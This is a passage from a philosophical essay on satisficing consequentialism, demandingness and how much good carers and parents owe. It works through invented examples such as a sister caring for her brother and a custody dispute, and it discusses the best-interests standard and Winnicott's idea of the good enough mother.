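2. Find an act that the rule permits although another act would have done more good.
3. Suppose that the better act would have been just as easy, and that the person had no other reason to avoid it.
4. The results are the same as before, so the rule still permits the worse act.

Bradley calls this the gratuitous prevention of goodness, and he counts an act as gratuitous when the person has no reason for it. Ana's choice of the worse clinic is an example.

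Mulgan gives an example on a larger scale, in which Achilles is locked in a room with a keypad and a screen that shows how many people in the world live in poverty. Whatever number he types, that many people will escape poverty and the door will open. Every number is equally easy to type. He types a large number that is well short of the one on the screen and says this is enough for one day. Mulgan argues that no threshold or percentage could justify stopping there.

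The example also shows that doing enough for others could mean doing enough for each person or doing enough in total. Slote's warrior, who wishes for his family to be comfortable, may do enough for each of them, but he does nothing for anybody else. A rule that required him to do enough for each person in the world would be almost as demanding as maximizing, while one that required only a certain total would excuse Achilles.

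In a later case, Mulgan went from neglect to killing. Turri, in *You Can’t Get Away With Murder That Easily*, sets out its details. A trolley carrying ten people is rolling towards a cliff. Mary is on a bridge above the track with a heavy sandbag, a light sandbag and a bystander named Bob, and she can do any of the following at no cost to herself:

| Mary's option | Who dies |
|---|---|
| Throw the heavy sandbag | Nobody |
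| Throw the light sandbag | Two passengers |
| Throw Bob | Bob and one passenger |
| Shoot Bob, so that his body stops the trolley | Bob |

If throwing the light sandbag is good enough, shooting Bob must be good enough too, because one more person survives. Maximizing consequentialists also have to defend some killings, but as Slater points out, they can at least reply that those killings lead to the best consequences. A satisficer has to defend shooting Bob even though throwing the heavy sandbag would have saved everybody.

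Mulgan thinks "good enough" sounds reasonable in ordinary life because we usually apply it to effort. He compares two doctors in an overstretched emergency ward. Steady tires easily and stops, exhausted, while many patients are still waiting. Speedy treats twice as many and stops while still fresh, with a few urgent cases left. Speedy has achieved more, in absolute terms and as a share of what was possible, yet only Steady has earned a rest. A rule based only on results therefore cannot permit Steady to stop without also permitting Speedy to stop.

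### Attempts to repair the rules

One possible fix is to forbid making things worse. Rogers argues that Bradley misread Hurka on this point. Hurka denied that people must improve a situation that is already good, but that doesn't mean they may make it worse. Rogers therefore considers a rule that an act must leave the situation at least as good as it was before. If Ben is already receiving care, this rule stops Ana from replacing it with worse care. It doesn't stop her from choosing the worse clinic, because going there still leaves Ben better off than he was.

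In such cases, Rogers distinguishes preventing a better result from merely precluding it. Ana would prevent a benefit that was already on its way if she cancelled Ben's arrangement, whereas choosing the worse clinic would preclude a benefit that had never been under way. Rogers doesn't think the distinction affects the argument. It may affect what Ben can complain about, since cancelling his arrangement also undoes a decision he had made for himself, but his loss is pointless in both cases.

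Turri adds that a result is good enough only if it is at least as good as the best one the agent could have achieved without sacrificing something of appreciable importance to her. Mary could throw the heavy sandbag without any such sacrifice, so no worse result is good enough, and Bob is safe. This condition also rules out both the worse clinic and Ana's replacement for Ben's arrangement.

Turri anticipates a reply in which Mary has a weak spine and the heavy sandbag would paralyse her. His condition then no longer rules out the alternatives. He points out that it doesn't approve them either, because he offers it only as a necessary condition for a good enough result. He also doubts that Mary would clearly have to accept paralysis. These are fair answers, but they leave the rule incomplete. Ana can use it to conclude that 60 isn't good enough for Ben, but if driving him would mean giving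 up something important to her, she can't use it to decide whether 80 is.

Bradley had considered a rule that takes the agent's sacrifice into account, and found that it forbids gratuitous shortfalls but allows others for feeble reasons. Suppose the arrangement Ben made requires Ana to answer one phone call a week. If any loss to her is an excuse, she may replace the arrangement to avoid the call, even if that leaves Ben 20 points worse off. The shortfall is not gratuitous, because she has a reason, but the reason is far too weak. Rogers calls such cases inappropriate rather than gratuitous, and he set out to exclude both.

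His final rule appears in full in *Accommodating Options*, which tests it against ordinary moral judgments. An act is right if it maximizes utility. Otherwise, it must meet three conditions:

1. The value of the resulting situation is at least n.
2. That situation is at least as good as the one before the act.
3. Every better alternative either would leave the agent significantly worse off than before or would not produce an appreciably better result.

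Whether an option counts as appreciably better depends partly on how much extra effort it takes. In one of Rogers's examples, Trent is relaxing on a bench and would slightly enjoy a candy bar from a nearby stand. The gain in pleasure is so small compared with the trouble of getting up to buy the candy bar that he may stay where he is. When the better option takes almost no extra effort, even a modest gain counts as appreciable.

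This handles Ana's choices well. She may not replace Ben's arrangement, because leaving it alone is appreciably better for him and takes nothing from her. She also may not choose the worse clinic, because 8 points for no extra effort is an appreciable gain. She may leave his arrangement running if driving him and moving in would each set her back significantly. Whether the weekly drives, with a burden of 10, would do so is a matter of judgment, and Rogers acknowledges that he has no precise method for deciding.

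Whether an option is permissible here depends almost entirely on the conditions about burden and about making things worse, and very little on n. The value of n matters mainly when things are bad, because if no option reaches n, the agent must maximize, whatever the burden. *Accommodating Options* gives the example of someone who would have to die to save a person whose life would be one unit better than her own. Similarly, if nothing could bring Ben up to n and the rule counted both their welfare, Ana might have to accept a loss of 60 to gain him 61. We expect more of people in emergencies, but not that much more. The rule also gives no way to set n.

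Another objection, from Mulgan, is that rules of this kind are no longer consequentialist because they define obligations partly by what agents have to give up. Rogers replies that the burden an act places on the agent is itself one of the act's results. The dispute matters to someone defending a theory, but Ana can use a rule that takes her burden into account whether or not it counts as consequentialist.

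Slater distinguishes outcome-satisficing from effort-satisficing, which requires a person to do at least as much good as they could with a certain amount of effort. He argues that this change isn't enough to fix the problem, and he doesn't offer another solution. He borrows a case from the philosopher Joe Horton in which two children are about to be crushed by a collapsing building. You can save one or both, but either way you will lose your arms. Nobody has to make that sacrifice, so you aren't required to make any effort or do any good. The simplest effort rule would therefore allow you to lose your arms and save one child when you could have saved both. Chappell's burden-based rule avoids this result, but Slater argues that it still permits some murders when the harmless alternative would be slightly harder.

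### One person's welfare or several people's

Some of these objections apply even when only one person is affected. Only Ben loses when Ana chooses the worse clinic, and only Hurka's man in pain suffers when his helper stops halfway. The objection about harm also applies outside trolley cases. If Ben is at 80 and n is 50, the unrepaired absolute rule allows Ana to make him 30 points worse off out of idle curiosity.

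Shooting Bob would kill him to save the passengers. We judge harm differently when the person who bears it also gets the benefit. A surgeon may cut into a consenting patient for the patient's own good, but Mary may not kill Bob for the good of other people. So the trolley case gives little guidance on whether Ana may put Ben through a painful treatment that would help him later.

Achilles' case also depends partly on the number of people affected. With only Ben to look after, enough for each person is the same as enough in total, but "enough" would be ambiguous again if Ana had a second brother to look after. But Achilles' excuse is just as poor when only one person is affected. If the keypad had set how far one poor family would rise out of poverty, he would still have had no reason to stop short.

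The original case for satisficing is also weaker when there is only one person to care for. Its defenders worried about demands that came largely from the huge number of strangers who need help, and one brother can't need as much as all of them. Ben can still need a great deal, as the option of moving in shows, but then the reason to limit what Ana must do is the burden on her rather than how well Ben is already doing.

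*Accommodating Options* also objects that Rogers's rule condemns people for what they do to themselves. By that rule, someone who tears a muscle by rushing at the gym acts wrongly, because he has made things worse. So does someone who takes a solo holiday in Belgium when he could just as easily have gone to Fiji and enjoyed it appreciably more. Most of us would say they acted foolishly, but not immorally. Someone who gives up his own trip to Fiji to pay for a friend's holiday in Belgium seems simply generous, but the rule condemns him too if the friend will enjoy Belgium appreciably less than the giver would have enjoyed Fiji.

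The generous friend's case depends on a trade-off between two people. The gym and solo holiday cases involve only one person's welfare, but that person is also the one choosing, and people are free to neglect their own interests in a way that they aren't free to neglect someone else's. Ben is free to book himself a holiday in Belgium even if he would have preferred Fiji. But if Ana is booking for him, both trips are equally easy to arrange, and she picks Belgium knowing he would much rather go to Fiji, he can reasonably ask her why. The strictness that makes Rogers's rule implausible for Ben's choices about himself is therefore much more reasonable for Ana's choices about him, unless he has told her that he doesn't mind where he goes.

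## Limits set by what helping costs the carer

Rogers combined a threshold for results with a condition about how much the better options would burden the agent. Other philosophers have dropped the threshold and limited only the burden. On their view, Ana must do the best she can for Ben until doing more would be too much to ask of her.

### The demandingness objection

Philosophers often introduce the worry that a moral theory can ask too much through a 1972 argument by Peter Singer. Pummer, in *Risky Giving*, gives its main premise as the claim that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything nearly as morally significant, it is wrong not to. Someone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond must therefore wade in, even if their shoes get muddy. But the premise also applies to giving money to people in extreme poverty, and there is always someone else to help.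 Case (2016), in *Rethinking Demandingness*, observes that few people think the average American acts wrongly by not giving away nearly all of their disposable income. According to the demandingness objection, a theory that implies otherwise asks too much and must be mistaken.

Samuel Scheffler's remedy was to let people give their own interests extra weight. Suppose Ana may count her own losses three times. The weekly drives to therapy burden her by 10, which counts as 30, so she has to make them only if Ben would gain more than 30. He would gain 10, so she may stay at home. Shelly Kagan objected that the same multiplication would let people do harm. If Ana's loss of 10 counts as 30, she could avoid it by taking something worth 25 to Ben, which ordinary morality does not permit.

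Sobel, in *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection*, agrees with Kagan but has a more basic complaint. In his example, Joe has two healthy kidneys and could live a decent but reduced life with one. Sally will die unless she gets the other. Many people feel that a morality that required Joe to give up a kidney would be too demanding. But a rule that spares Joe lets Sally die, and she loses more than he would have lost. If demandingness were only a matter of how much people lose, the lenient rule would be the more demanding one. We think otherwise because we already assume that the losses a morality requires people to bear matter more than the losses it allows to befall them. Sobel concludes that the demandingness objection depends on this assumption and so cannot support it.

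Defenders of the objection reply that we can ask whether Joe has enough reason to comply with the demand, and whether he would deserve blame for refusing. These questions don't arise for Sally, who has bad luck but isn't being told to do anything. Chappell thinks this explains why we focus on the burden on the helper. He leaves it open whether we should trust intuitions that let affluent people neglect the poor.

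Sobel's example applies to carers too, because a limit that protects Ana also limits what Ben gets. This hardly matters in their original situation, because Ben would gain so little from her moving in. But suppose that Ben couldn't feed or wash himself and would fall to 20 without her. Sparing Ana a burden of 60 would then leave him 80 points worse off than if she moved in, and the size of her burden alone wouldn't justify the claim that moving in is too much to ask.

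### Doing the best within a limit

Chappell, in *Willpower Satisficing*, proposes a structure that he calls constrained maximizing. An act is permissible if and only if it does at least as much good as every alternative that is either:

1. acceptably burdensome, or
2. no more burdensome than the act itself.

Suppose Ana has to accept a burden of up to 10. Driving Ben to therapy falls within that limit and brings him to 90, the most she can do for him without exceeding it, so she may drive him. She may not leave his own arrangement running at 80, because driving is better for him and the burden is acceptable. Replacing his arrangement with hers would leave him at only 60 and save her no trouble, so she may not do that either. Moving in far exceeds the limit, but it does the most for Ben, so she may do that too. It is supererogatory, meaning good to do but more than duty requires.

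These verdicts depend on where the limit is set. If it were 9, Ana could leave the arrangement alone and driving would become the supererogatory option, while a limit of 60 would require her to move in.

The second clause forbids waste above the limit. If Ana moves in, she needs a reason to cook Ben meals he dislikes. With only the first clause, she wouldn't need one, as long as he still ended up at 90 or better. So the rule avoids Bradley's objection about gratuitous shortfalls wherever the limit is set.

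Chappell's account also explains going beyond duty more believably. In this account, an act goes beyond duty only if it takes more from the agent than she can be morally required to give. If going beyond duty meant exceeding a threshold for results, Ana could do it by sitting in her chair while Ben's own arrangement brought him to 80.

### Effort of will or lost welfare

Chappell measures burdens by how much willpower an act takes. He compares two people who could save many lives by giving up the same share of their savings. One has never considered giving so much and would have to arrange the transfer. The other set up the transfer while sleepwalking, began to get used to the idea in a dream, and now only has to let the transfer go through. The first person has the harder task, even though both would lose the same amount of money.

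Looking after oneself can also take effort without involving a loss. A lazy person may know that exercise will make them feel better, even during the workout, and still struggle to go. The effort that counts is getting to the gym, and the strain of lifting weights counts only if it takes willpower or feels unpleasant. Chappell thinks that measuring by effort also helps with Sobel's puzzle. The rule that spares Joe is terrible for Sally, but it doesn't require her to do anything difficult.

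This account fits some of what carers find hard. Ringing Ben after a quarrel might take Ana more willpower than an afternoon of driving, though she loses nothing by calling. The account is much less convincing for people who find sacrifice easy. Suppose a devoted sister could leave a job she loves without any inner struggle, and her brother would gain slightly more than she lost. Chappell's rule requires her to leave it. He would say that this is no great burden, since she only has to follow her own good impulses.

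Chappell accepts a similar conclusion about Adam, who has taken a pill that temporarily suppresses his emotions. Adam can save either his best friend or five strangers. He knows he will be devastated for the rest of his life if his friend dies, but at the moment he could let him die without effort. Chappell says that if saving the five really is best, Adam must do it.

A hybrid measure could count both effort and lost welfare. Chappell mentions this possibility but prefers to do without it, partly because it would be hard to say how to balance the two. Carers have more reason to want a hybrid measure, because a limit based only on willpower doesn't protect people who find it easy to neglect themselves, and they seem to need protection most.

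If the burden is lost welfare and the rule counts everybody's welfare, as Chappell's does, the rule would forbid Ana to move in, because that option has the lowest total of her four once her loss is subtracted. We can avoid this problem by counting only the good done to Ben, as the verdicts above did, or by treating her burden purely as effort.

### Where the limit comes from

So far the limit of 10 is arbitrary. Chappell derives a principled limit from the view that people deserve blame when their actions show too little concern for others. He takes concern to combine how much a person values others' welfare with how much effort they will make to promote it. The limit for a particular person at a particular time is the effort they must be willing to make to count as adequately concerned.

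This means the limit varies with character. Chappell imagines starting out as a selfish jerk who needs a lot of willpower to treat others decently. Later he becomes more sympathetic and needs only a quarter as much, so his limit falls by the same proportion. Similarly, Ana can't excuse herself by saying that she has never liked Ben and finds it a strain to be decent to him. She has to put up with more strain than a fonder sister would. If she wanted to spoil his recovery, the limit would rise to however much willpower she needed to stop herself, because nobody with adequate concern for him would want that.

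Chappell accepts that, on this approach, we have to know what deserves blame before we can know what is permissible. We therefore can't use the rule to work out whether Ana would be to blame for refusing to drive. We first need a view of how much effort an adequately concerned sister would make, and people who disagree about that will disagree about the limit.

The objection that Chappell considers most serious concerns people's own projects. Training for a marathon or practising an instrument takes willpower, and the same effort could usually do more good if it went to somebody else, so the rule seems to forbid both. He tentatively replies that we should consider what it would be like to give up such projects as a policy. Ana might find it no harder to visit Ben this evening than to practise the piano, but giving up all such projects for life would be very hard. If someone would find that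 no harder than keeping them, Chappell accepts that they ought to do it, because other people's lives matter more than our hobbies.

### Small differences in effort

Slater argues that constrained maximizing is too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. Suppose you take your mother out for a meal, though you have no duty to, and choose your favourite restaurant. The two of you would have been slightly happier in total at hers. If going to either restaurant takes the same effort, your choice is wrong under constrained maximizing. Slater admits that a defender could call this a minor wrong that doesn't warrant criticism, and he puts more weight on the cases where the rule is too lenient.

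In a variation on Joe Horton's example, you would lose your arms by saving either one child or both, and you would also catch a cold from the second child. Both rescues exceed the acceptable burden, and saving both children is better but very slightly harder than saving one. The rule therefore lets you give up your arms for one child and leave the second to die in order to avoid a cold.

We could try to fix this by comparing acts that take roughly the same effort. Slater tests the idea on a donor who finds any sum from £50 to £99 about equally hard to give, but £100 noticeably harder. The first £50 saves a child, each further pound buys that child some small benefit, and £100 saves a second child. If the donor has to compare only the sums that are about equally hard to give, she must give £99 and may stop there, even though one more pound would save the second child. If she then has to consider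 the sums just above £99, she must go up to £100 and repeat the comparison from there. When each small increase does more good, she may never reach a point where she can stop.

Carers know this problem well. One more visit a week is hardly any extra trouble, and neither is the one after that.

### Comparing the benefit with the burden

Weber thinks these problems arise because Chappell's limit applies to burdens alone. He proposes two conditions instead. No alternative that is equally or less burdensome may have a better outcome, and no more burdensome alternative may do enough additional good to justify its additional burden. To test the second condition, he divides one by the other:

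ratio = (good done by the better act − good done by the chosen act) ÷ (burden of the better act − burden of the chosen act)

If the ratio passes a threshold, which Weber doesn't specify, the agent must do the better act. Suppose we count only the good done to Ben. If Ana drives him each week instead of leaving him to his own arrangement, he gains 10 and she is burdened by 10, a ratio of 1. If she moves in instead of driving him, he gains another 10 and she is burdened by another 50, a ratio of 0.2. With a threshold of 2, she may leave his arrangement alone. With a threshold of 0.5, she must at least drive him but needn't move in. Under the first condition, she may not replace his arrangement with a worse one, whatever the threshold.

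On this view, an act that burdens the carer very little can be optional or required, depending on how much good it does. Weber describes sitting comfortably at home in bad weather with a spare bouquet that an elderly neighbour would mildly enjoy. Chappell's rule requires him to deliver the flowers, because the trip is well within any sensible limit on burdens. Weber thinks it would be absurd for the neighbour to resent him for staying in, and he may stay in under the ratio view because the benefit is so small. But when a tiny burden would secure a large benefit, the ratio is high. If Ana could save Ben from losing 20 points with a phone call that burdened her by 1, the ratio would be 20, and it would be hard to defend a threshold that excused her. For the same reason, the rescuer in Slater's example must save the second child and catch the cold.

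At the other extreme, Weber thinks no burden is too great for morality to require. Suppose you are stuck on a railway track and can save yourself only by blowing up the oncoming train with its passengers. Weber thinks you must not blow it up, even though you will certainly die. Chappell might reply that adequate concern would raise the limit in such a case, but if the limit rises whenever the stakes do, it is no longer very different from a ratio.

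Without a fixed limit, obligations can mount up. If €50 saves a life and is worth giving, the next €50 may be too. The philosopher Ulla Wessels suggests a bulk discount, under which people who already carry heavy burdens have to do less for the same amount of good. Weber thinks the discount is unnecessary because money matters more to us the less we have, so each further €50 is a greater sacrifice. He reasons similarly about effort. If the twenty-first hour of work takes more willpower than the first, the ratio already reflects this, and if it takes no more, he sees no reason to treat the two hours differently.

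This seems wrong for a carer who has done far more than her share. Suppose one daughter has nursed her father for five years and another has done nothing. Sitting with him tonight would be equally easy for either daughter, and he would benefit equally. Weber's ratio is the same for both, but we would expect the second daughter to go. Chappell suggests that a person's limit might depend partly on their past efforts, which would fit this case better.

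Slater also objects to using a ratio when burdens are measured by willpower. He changes the trolley case so that the woman who could shoot Bob hates him. She would lose her legs on the way to either the gun or the sandbag, so she may also do nothing. Going for the sandbag would take vastly more willpower because she longs to shoot Bob. The extra good divided by the extra effort is therefore low, and under the ratio she may kill him. A resentful carer could use the same reasoning to excuse smaller cruelties. We could instead measure the effort an ordinary person would need, but that would not reflect how hard the act is for the person doing it. It might be enough to ignore difficulty that comes from ill will, much as Chappell raises the limit for people with too little concern.

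### Being free not to help, but not to help badly

Constrained maximizing and the ratio can both imply that Ana may refuse to help in some way but must do it well if she does help. Horton showed that this combination is puzzling. In his original case, you would lose your arms whether you saved one child or two. It seems permissible to save neither and wrong to save only one, so it seems to follow that you ought to save neither rather than save only one. But suppose you dislike one of the children and are willing to save only the other. It would be strange if you then ought to keep your arms and let both die.

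Horton's solution depends on what you are willing to do. If you are willing to lose your arms to save one child, you can't cite that loss as a reason not to save both, so you must save both. If you won't do that, you should still save one. Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, points out two difficulties. First, anyone who makes a sacrifice was willing to make it, so on Horton's view no one who makes a sacrifice does more than duty requires. Second, if two people both keep their arms, the one who was willing to lose them has acted wrongly, but the one who was unwilling has not.

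Pummer thinks a conditional obligation describes the situation better. In *Whether and Where to Give*, he imagines that you can stop one of two runaway trains by putting your arm on the track. One train threatens a single person and the other threatens a hundred. You don't have to give up your arm. But if you are going to, you must save the hundred, because saving only the one would mean deliberately refusing to do something much better that requires no extra sacrifice. He thinks this holds even if saving the hundred would also give you a mild sore throat, though he might make an exception for people who are very badly off or have already sacrificed a great deal. His principle applies only when the better act is much better, so it doesn't cover choices like where to eat.

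Pummer suggests that people may need the right kind of reason for doing nothing, such as keeping an arm they would lose by helping. Wanting to avoid the wrong of helping badly isn't a good excuse for doing nothing when they could avoid that wrong just as easily by helping well.

He also gives a conditional permission to people who aren't going to do the best thing. In one of his cases, you can save a hundred children by pressing a button that will drop you into a pit of burning coals. A second button would do the same to you and save the same hundred, but would also prevent another child from losing a foot. It is wrong to press the first button, since the second is no worse for you. But if you aren't going to press the second, you may press the first, because it would be absurd to say that you should let a hundred children die instead.

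Ana is therefore free not to move in. If she does move in, she must run the household in the way that is much better for Ben, provided it is no harder for her. If she is never going to run it that way, she may still move in, as long as he is better off with her there.

### What is required and what there is most reason to do

All these rules reduce what Ana must do, but Case denies that this makes morality less demanding. He thinks people who find a theory too demanding are really objecting to what it implies they have most reason to do, all things considered. To show that requirements alone aren't the problem, he imagines a burdensome law that everybody agrees is useless and nobody enforces. The law requires a lot, but we don't worry about its demands because we have no good reason to meet them.

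Satisficing lowers the requirement but doesn't change the reasons for doing more. Scalar consequentialism doesn't change them either. It drops the categories of right and wrong and ranks acts only as better or worse. Its defenders say we don't need to call murder wrong, because its badness gives us just as strong a reason to avoid it. Case replies that the good done by famine relief must then give us just as strong a reason to donate, even if donating isn't called a duty. If Ana has most reason to move in, she may not take much comfort from the fact that she doesn't have to.

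Ana might answer that Ben could fairly resent her for breaking a duty, but not for failing to do something extra. Case doubts that this difference affects how demanding a moral theory is. He imagines two theories that agree about a man's reasons for acting and differ only over whether he would deserve blame for not acting. He thinks it becomes less clear that one demands more than the other as we look at them more closely. But Case underrates how much blame matters between people who are close. Ana could accept that it would have been better to move in and still be badly hurt if Ben treated her as having wronged him.

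Chappell can accept much of Case's argument, because he is a maximizer only about what we have most reason to do and a satisficer only about what we are obliged to do. He also treats the strength of reasons as scalar, and thinks that meeting an obligation adds no reason of its own. We should therefore prefer that Joe give an extra $500 to an effective charity than that Jane give an extra $499, even if only Jane's gift would lift her from acting wrongly to acting rightly. Chappell thinks obligations still matter because they mark the point below which other people can properly hold us to account. They also give people who often fall short of the best a second standard that they can be firmer about keeping. Between the obligatory minimum and the best, he sees no further rule about how high to aim, though doing more good is always better.

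Suppose again that Ana's limit is 10 and that her burdens consist only of effort. She then has most reason to move in, but she is obliged only to drive Ben to therapy. She has reason to move in rather than drive him because he would gain 10 points. Her reason not to replace his arrangement is twice as strong, because he would lose 20 points if she did.

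## What parents owe a child: the best or a good enough upbringing

Unlike Ben, who can arrange his own care and tell Ana what he wants, a small child needs somebody else to decide where they live and which treatments they have. This is why the debate about how much good a carer should aim for is most developed in the case of parents. Much of it concerns the best interests standard, the principle that decisions about a child should aim at what is best for that child. Article 3 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which *Telling is Caring* quotes, sets a slightly weaker standard. It makes the child's best interests "a primary consideration", which allows other considerations to count too.

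People apply the standard of doing what is best for the child to three separate questions: how parents should decide, who should be the parent, and when the state may overrule a parent. A mother may be right to look for the best school for her daughter, but it doesn't follow that a neighbour who would find a better school should raise the girl, or that a judge should choose the school.

### How parents should decide

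The philosopher Jeffrey Blustein thinks the seemingly unassailable maxim that parents should do what is in their child's best interests is open to objection once it is taken seriously. He calls the theory behind it optimizing parentalism and defends satisficing parentalism instead. His two main objections are to the demands optimizing makes on parents and to the effects it would have on society if it became part of a national policy for raising children. He adds that parents who optimize for one child may be unable to do so for the others. He takes "best" to mean the best combination of a child's interests, so an optimizing parent needn't maximize health, schooling and fun separately.

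*Feeding Infants* (Moriarty and Davies, 2023) discusses Fiona Woollard's explanation of why a duty to give a child every benefit, unless something outweighed it, would be so demanding. A mother could benefit her child in countless ways, so she would need an excuse for each one she left out and would be constantly open to criticism. Woollard thinks this would damage a mother's well-being and her control over her own life, even if no single task were much of a burden. She also thinks the reasoning behind such a duty is mistaken, because a duty to benefit one's child doesn't imply a duty to perform each act that would benefit them, just as a duty to make others happy leaves some choice about whom to help and when. Pierik and Verweij, in *Reconsidering Inducing Immunity?*, go further and suggest that the strict language of obligation is often out of place in a family, where a parent's role is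 one of care and responsibility.

Optimizing could go wrong as a policy in schooling, because part of the value of a good education is that it puts a child ahead of other children. If all parents bought as much tutoring as they could, the children would work harder and few would end up further ahead. In *The Best Available Parent*, Gheaus (2021) sets a very high standard for parents in other respects, but thinks justice probably limits how far they may go in giving their children this kind of advantage. She sees no such limit on patience, kindness or good judgement, which usually take nothing from other children.

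A narrower duty to optimize might survive these objections. Parents could be free to decide how many benefits to provide but still have to do their reasonable best at anything as essential as feeding. Moriarty and Davies construct this view from Pummer's argument that people who choose to help should avoid helping badly, and they test it on breastfeeding. The World Health Organization recommends feeding babies only breast milk for six months, on demand and without bottles. Most of the evidence for the health benefits is observational, and in rich countries parents who breastfeed also tend to be wealthier and better educated. But Moriarty and Davies argue that even if all the benefits are real, the best option for a baby's health may not be the best for the baby overall. About a fifth of breastfeeding parents get mastitis, a painful inflammation of the breast. A parent who is in pain and always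 needed for feeding may be less able to give the baby other things, an older child may get less attention, and the baby has less chance to bond with other people who could have bottle-fed them.

Parents can judge such things better than a health agency can, though they will often be unsure. Moriarty and Davies therefore recommend "pragmatic satisficing", in which parents choose a way of feeding that is good enough and stop worrying about whether another would be slightly better. This is Simon's rule for stopping a search, so it doesn't excuse a father who knows which of two equally convenient formulas suits his baby but buys the other.

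### Winnicott's good enough mother

Donald Winnicott, an English paediatrician and psychoanalyst, made famous the phrase "good enough mother", by which he meant a mother who adapts almost completely to her baby at first, then adapts less as the baby becomes able to wait. In the beginning, milk arrives almost as soon as the baby feels hungry. Later, the baby meets small frustrations, gets through them, and gradually learns that wanting something doesn't make it happen. Medical Xpress (2023) similarly advises that, as children grow, parents needn't meet every need immediately and can let them get used to some uncertainty while still responding to their basic needs.

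A mother who kept meeting every need immediately would hold her child back. If Winnicott is right, gradually failing to do so is part of the best upbringing, and a maximizer who understood child development would do it too. The mother he describes is unlike Slote's hotel manager, who could have given the family something better and didn't. She is also unlike a neglectful parent, whose failures come too early or are too large for the child to cope with.

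Child protection workers nevertheless often use "good enough" to mean minimally competent. In *The "Good Enough" Parent*, Choate and Engstrom (2014) found no guidance in research or clinical writing on how workers should apply the term, so the standard is likely to vary from one worker to the next. Ainsworth, whom Winnicott taught at the London School of Economics, wants to return to the original idea in *The best interests of the child* (2021). He prefers it to the best interests standard because it treats the parent-child relationship as the basis of healthy growth instead of considering the child in isolation.

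### Who should raise a child

States normally let people raise the children they conceive, without checking whether anyone else would do it better. Gheaus thinks this needs a justification, and her argument runs as follows:

1. A parent controls a great deal of another person's life.
2. Control over a person requires that person's consent or, failing that, must serve their interests without violating anyone else's rights. The interests of whoever has the control can't justify it.
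3. Small children can't consent.
4. So the right to raise a child belongs to whoever, among the people willing to do it, would serve the child's interests best.

Shields (2022) points out in *Won't Somebody Please Think of the Parents?* that a rule giving children to anyone who would raise them well enough could also be entirely for the children's sake, so Gheaus's conclusion doesn't yet follow. Gheaus can answer with Pettit's reply to Slote, because if the adults' interests don't count, it is hard to find any reason to choose the worse of two good enough parents.

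She thinks the role of parent should go to whoever would do it best, but she doesn't require parents to do the best possible for the child once they have it. She compares parents with surgeons. We can license the people who would serve patients best without making them their patients' slaves. Parents still have duties to themselves and to others, and children learn from watching adults balance their own interests against other people's.

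Most philosophers who write about this hold a dual-interest view, which gives weight to the adults' interests as well as the child's. Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift argue that raising a child gives many adults something no other relationship can, because a child depends on a parent so completely and loves so unreservedly. They conclude that adults who would be adequate parents have a right to the opportunity, even if others would do better. Gheaus replies with an emergency in which some rescuers would save the same people as others, but more slowly and with more suffering. Taking part might be the most valuable thing the slower rescuers ever did, but that gives them no claim to push the faster ones aside.

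On Shields's own version, the Dual Comparative View, an upbringing can be good enough even if it falls short of the best available alternative, provided that the shortfall matters no more than the parents' interest in raising the child. He rejects the more lenient view that parents keep their rights as long as they don't abuse or neglect the child.

An invented custody case shows the difference. Two-year-old Leo has lived for six months with Carla, who has adopted him. Daniel, his biological father, asks a court for custody. With everything counted, including the distress of moving, Leo's upbringing would be worth 80 points of welfare to him with Carla and 85 with Daniel. Carla's interest in continuing to raise him matters as much as 10 points of Leo's welfare.

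On Shields's view, Carla keeps Leo, because the shortfall is 5 and her interest is worth 10. If Daniel could offer 95, the shortfall would be 15 and her care would no longer count as good enough. This works like the comparative rule for satisficing, but it is less arbitrary because the parent's interest sets the allowed shortfall. However, that interest is hard to measure on the same scale as Leo's welfare. Shields accepts less for Leo because what Carla would lose also matters, so he isn't recommending what Tucker calls true satisficing.

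Gheaus's principle seems to imply that Daniel should raise Leo, since 85 is more than 80. But in *Sufficientarian Parenting Must be Child-Centered* (2017), her reply to an earlier statement of Shields's view, she agrees that Carla should keep him. In most real cases, a move would harm a child so much that an adequate parent is already the best one available. Given these numbers, that isn't true of Carla, so Gheaus needs another argument, from the philosopher Peter Vallentyne. If parents could lose a child whenever someone better came along, many loving people would be too frightened to become parents, and children in general would be worse off. Carla therefore keeps custody for the sake of children, and her own loss plays no part in the justification.

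Shields (2017), in *Reply to Critics*, treats this as another appeal to Leo's attachment to Carla and objects that his view already counts the harm of breaking it. His objection misses the argument, which is about other children whom good parents might decline to raise. However, the argument would no longer protect Carla if the court could move Leo without discouraging anyone else. Shields's later article says that taking a child from a good parent for a marginal gain would be deeply unjust even in rare cases, because of what it would do to the parent. That seems right, and a theory that considers only children's interests can't explain it.

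Suppose instead that the adoption was never completed, so the court is deciding for the first time who has the right to raise Leo. On Gheaus's view, Daniel should then have him, because her argument for secure custody no longer helps Carla. A dual-interest view would still let the judge consider what losing Leo would mean to Carla and what raising him would mean to Daniel. If neither adult had any relationship with the child, the disagreement might disappear. Gheaus imagines such a case, in which storks deliver babies to strangers, and Shields accepts that a comparative view like his could then lead to much the same choices as hers.

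In February 2026, Gheaus restated her position in an essay also called *The Best Available Parent*, on the Blog of the APA. She considers a dispute between adoptive and biological parents over a toddler, where some disruption is unavoidable and a court may be able to tell who would be the better parent. She thinks the judge should ignore how much the role means to each side. If an adult needed a guardian because of their mental state, we would choose someone who would do the job well, and an older sibling's longing to do it would matter only as evidence of how well they would do it. She is much more cautious about newborns. People disagree about what makes an excellent parent, and nobody can predict most of what a particular baby will need, so she says it would be madness to break the bonds formed in pregnancy to search for an optimal parent. Her view would therefore let nearly all birth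 parents keep their babies, for the babies' sake rather than the parents'.

Gheaus also thinks Shields is badly placed to appeal to Carla's interests, because he believes that justice is largely about people having enough and that adults can flourish without raising children. Carla could therefore have enough without Leo, so it is unclear why her interest should justify controlling his life. Shields answers that principles that suit competent adults may not carry over to small children, whose lives somebody has to control. He also thinks only some of a child's interests are weighty enough to override everything else. He imagines a mother who leaves a dreadful job for her dream job, in a town that is somewhat worse for children. If only the child's interests counted, she could lose custody for taking it.

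He also has a good answer to the rescue example. A rescuer who has to stand aside misses an opportunity, while a parent who loses a child may be devastated. Gheaus's 2026 essay repeats the argument from guardianship but doesn't address this difference. Her case is convincing when strangers compete to adopt a baby, but much weaker against someone who is already raising the child well.

### When the state may overrule a parent

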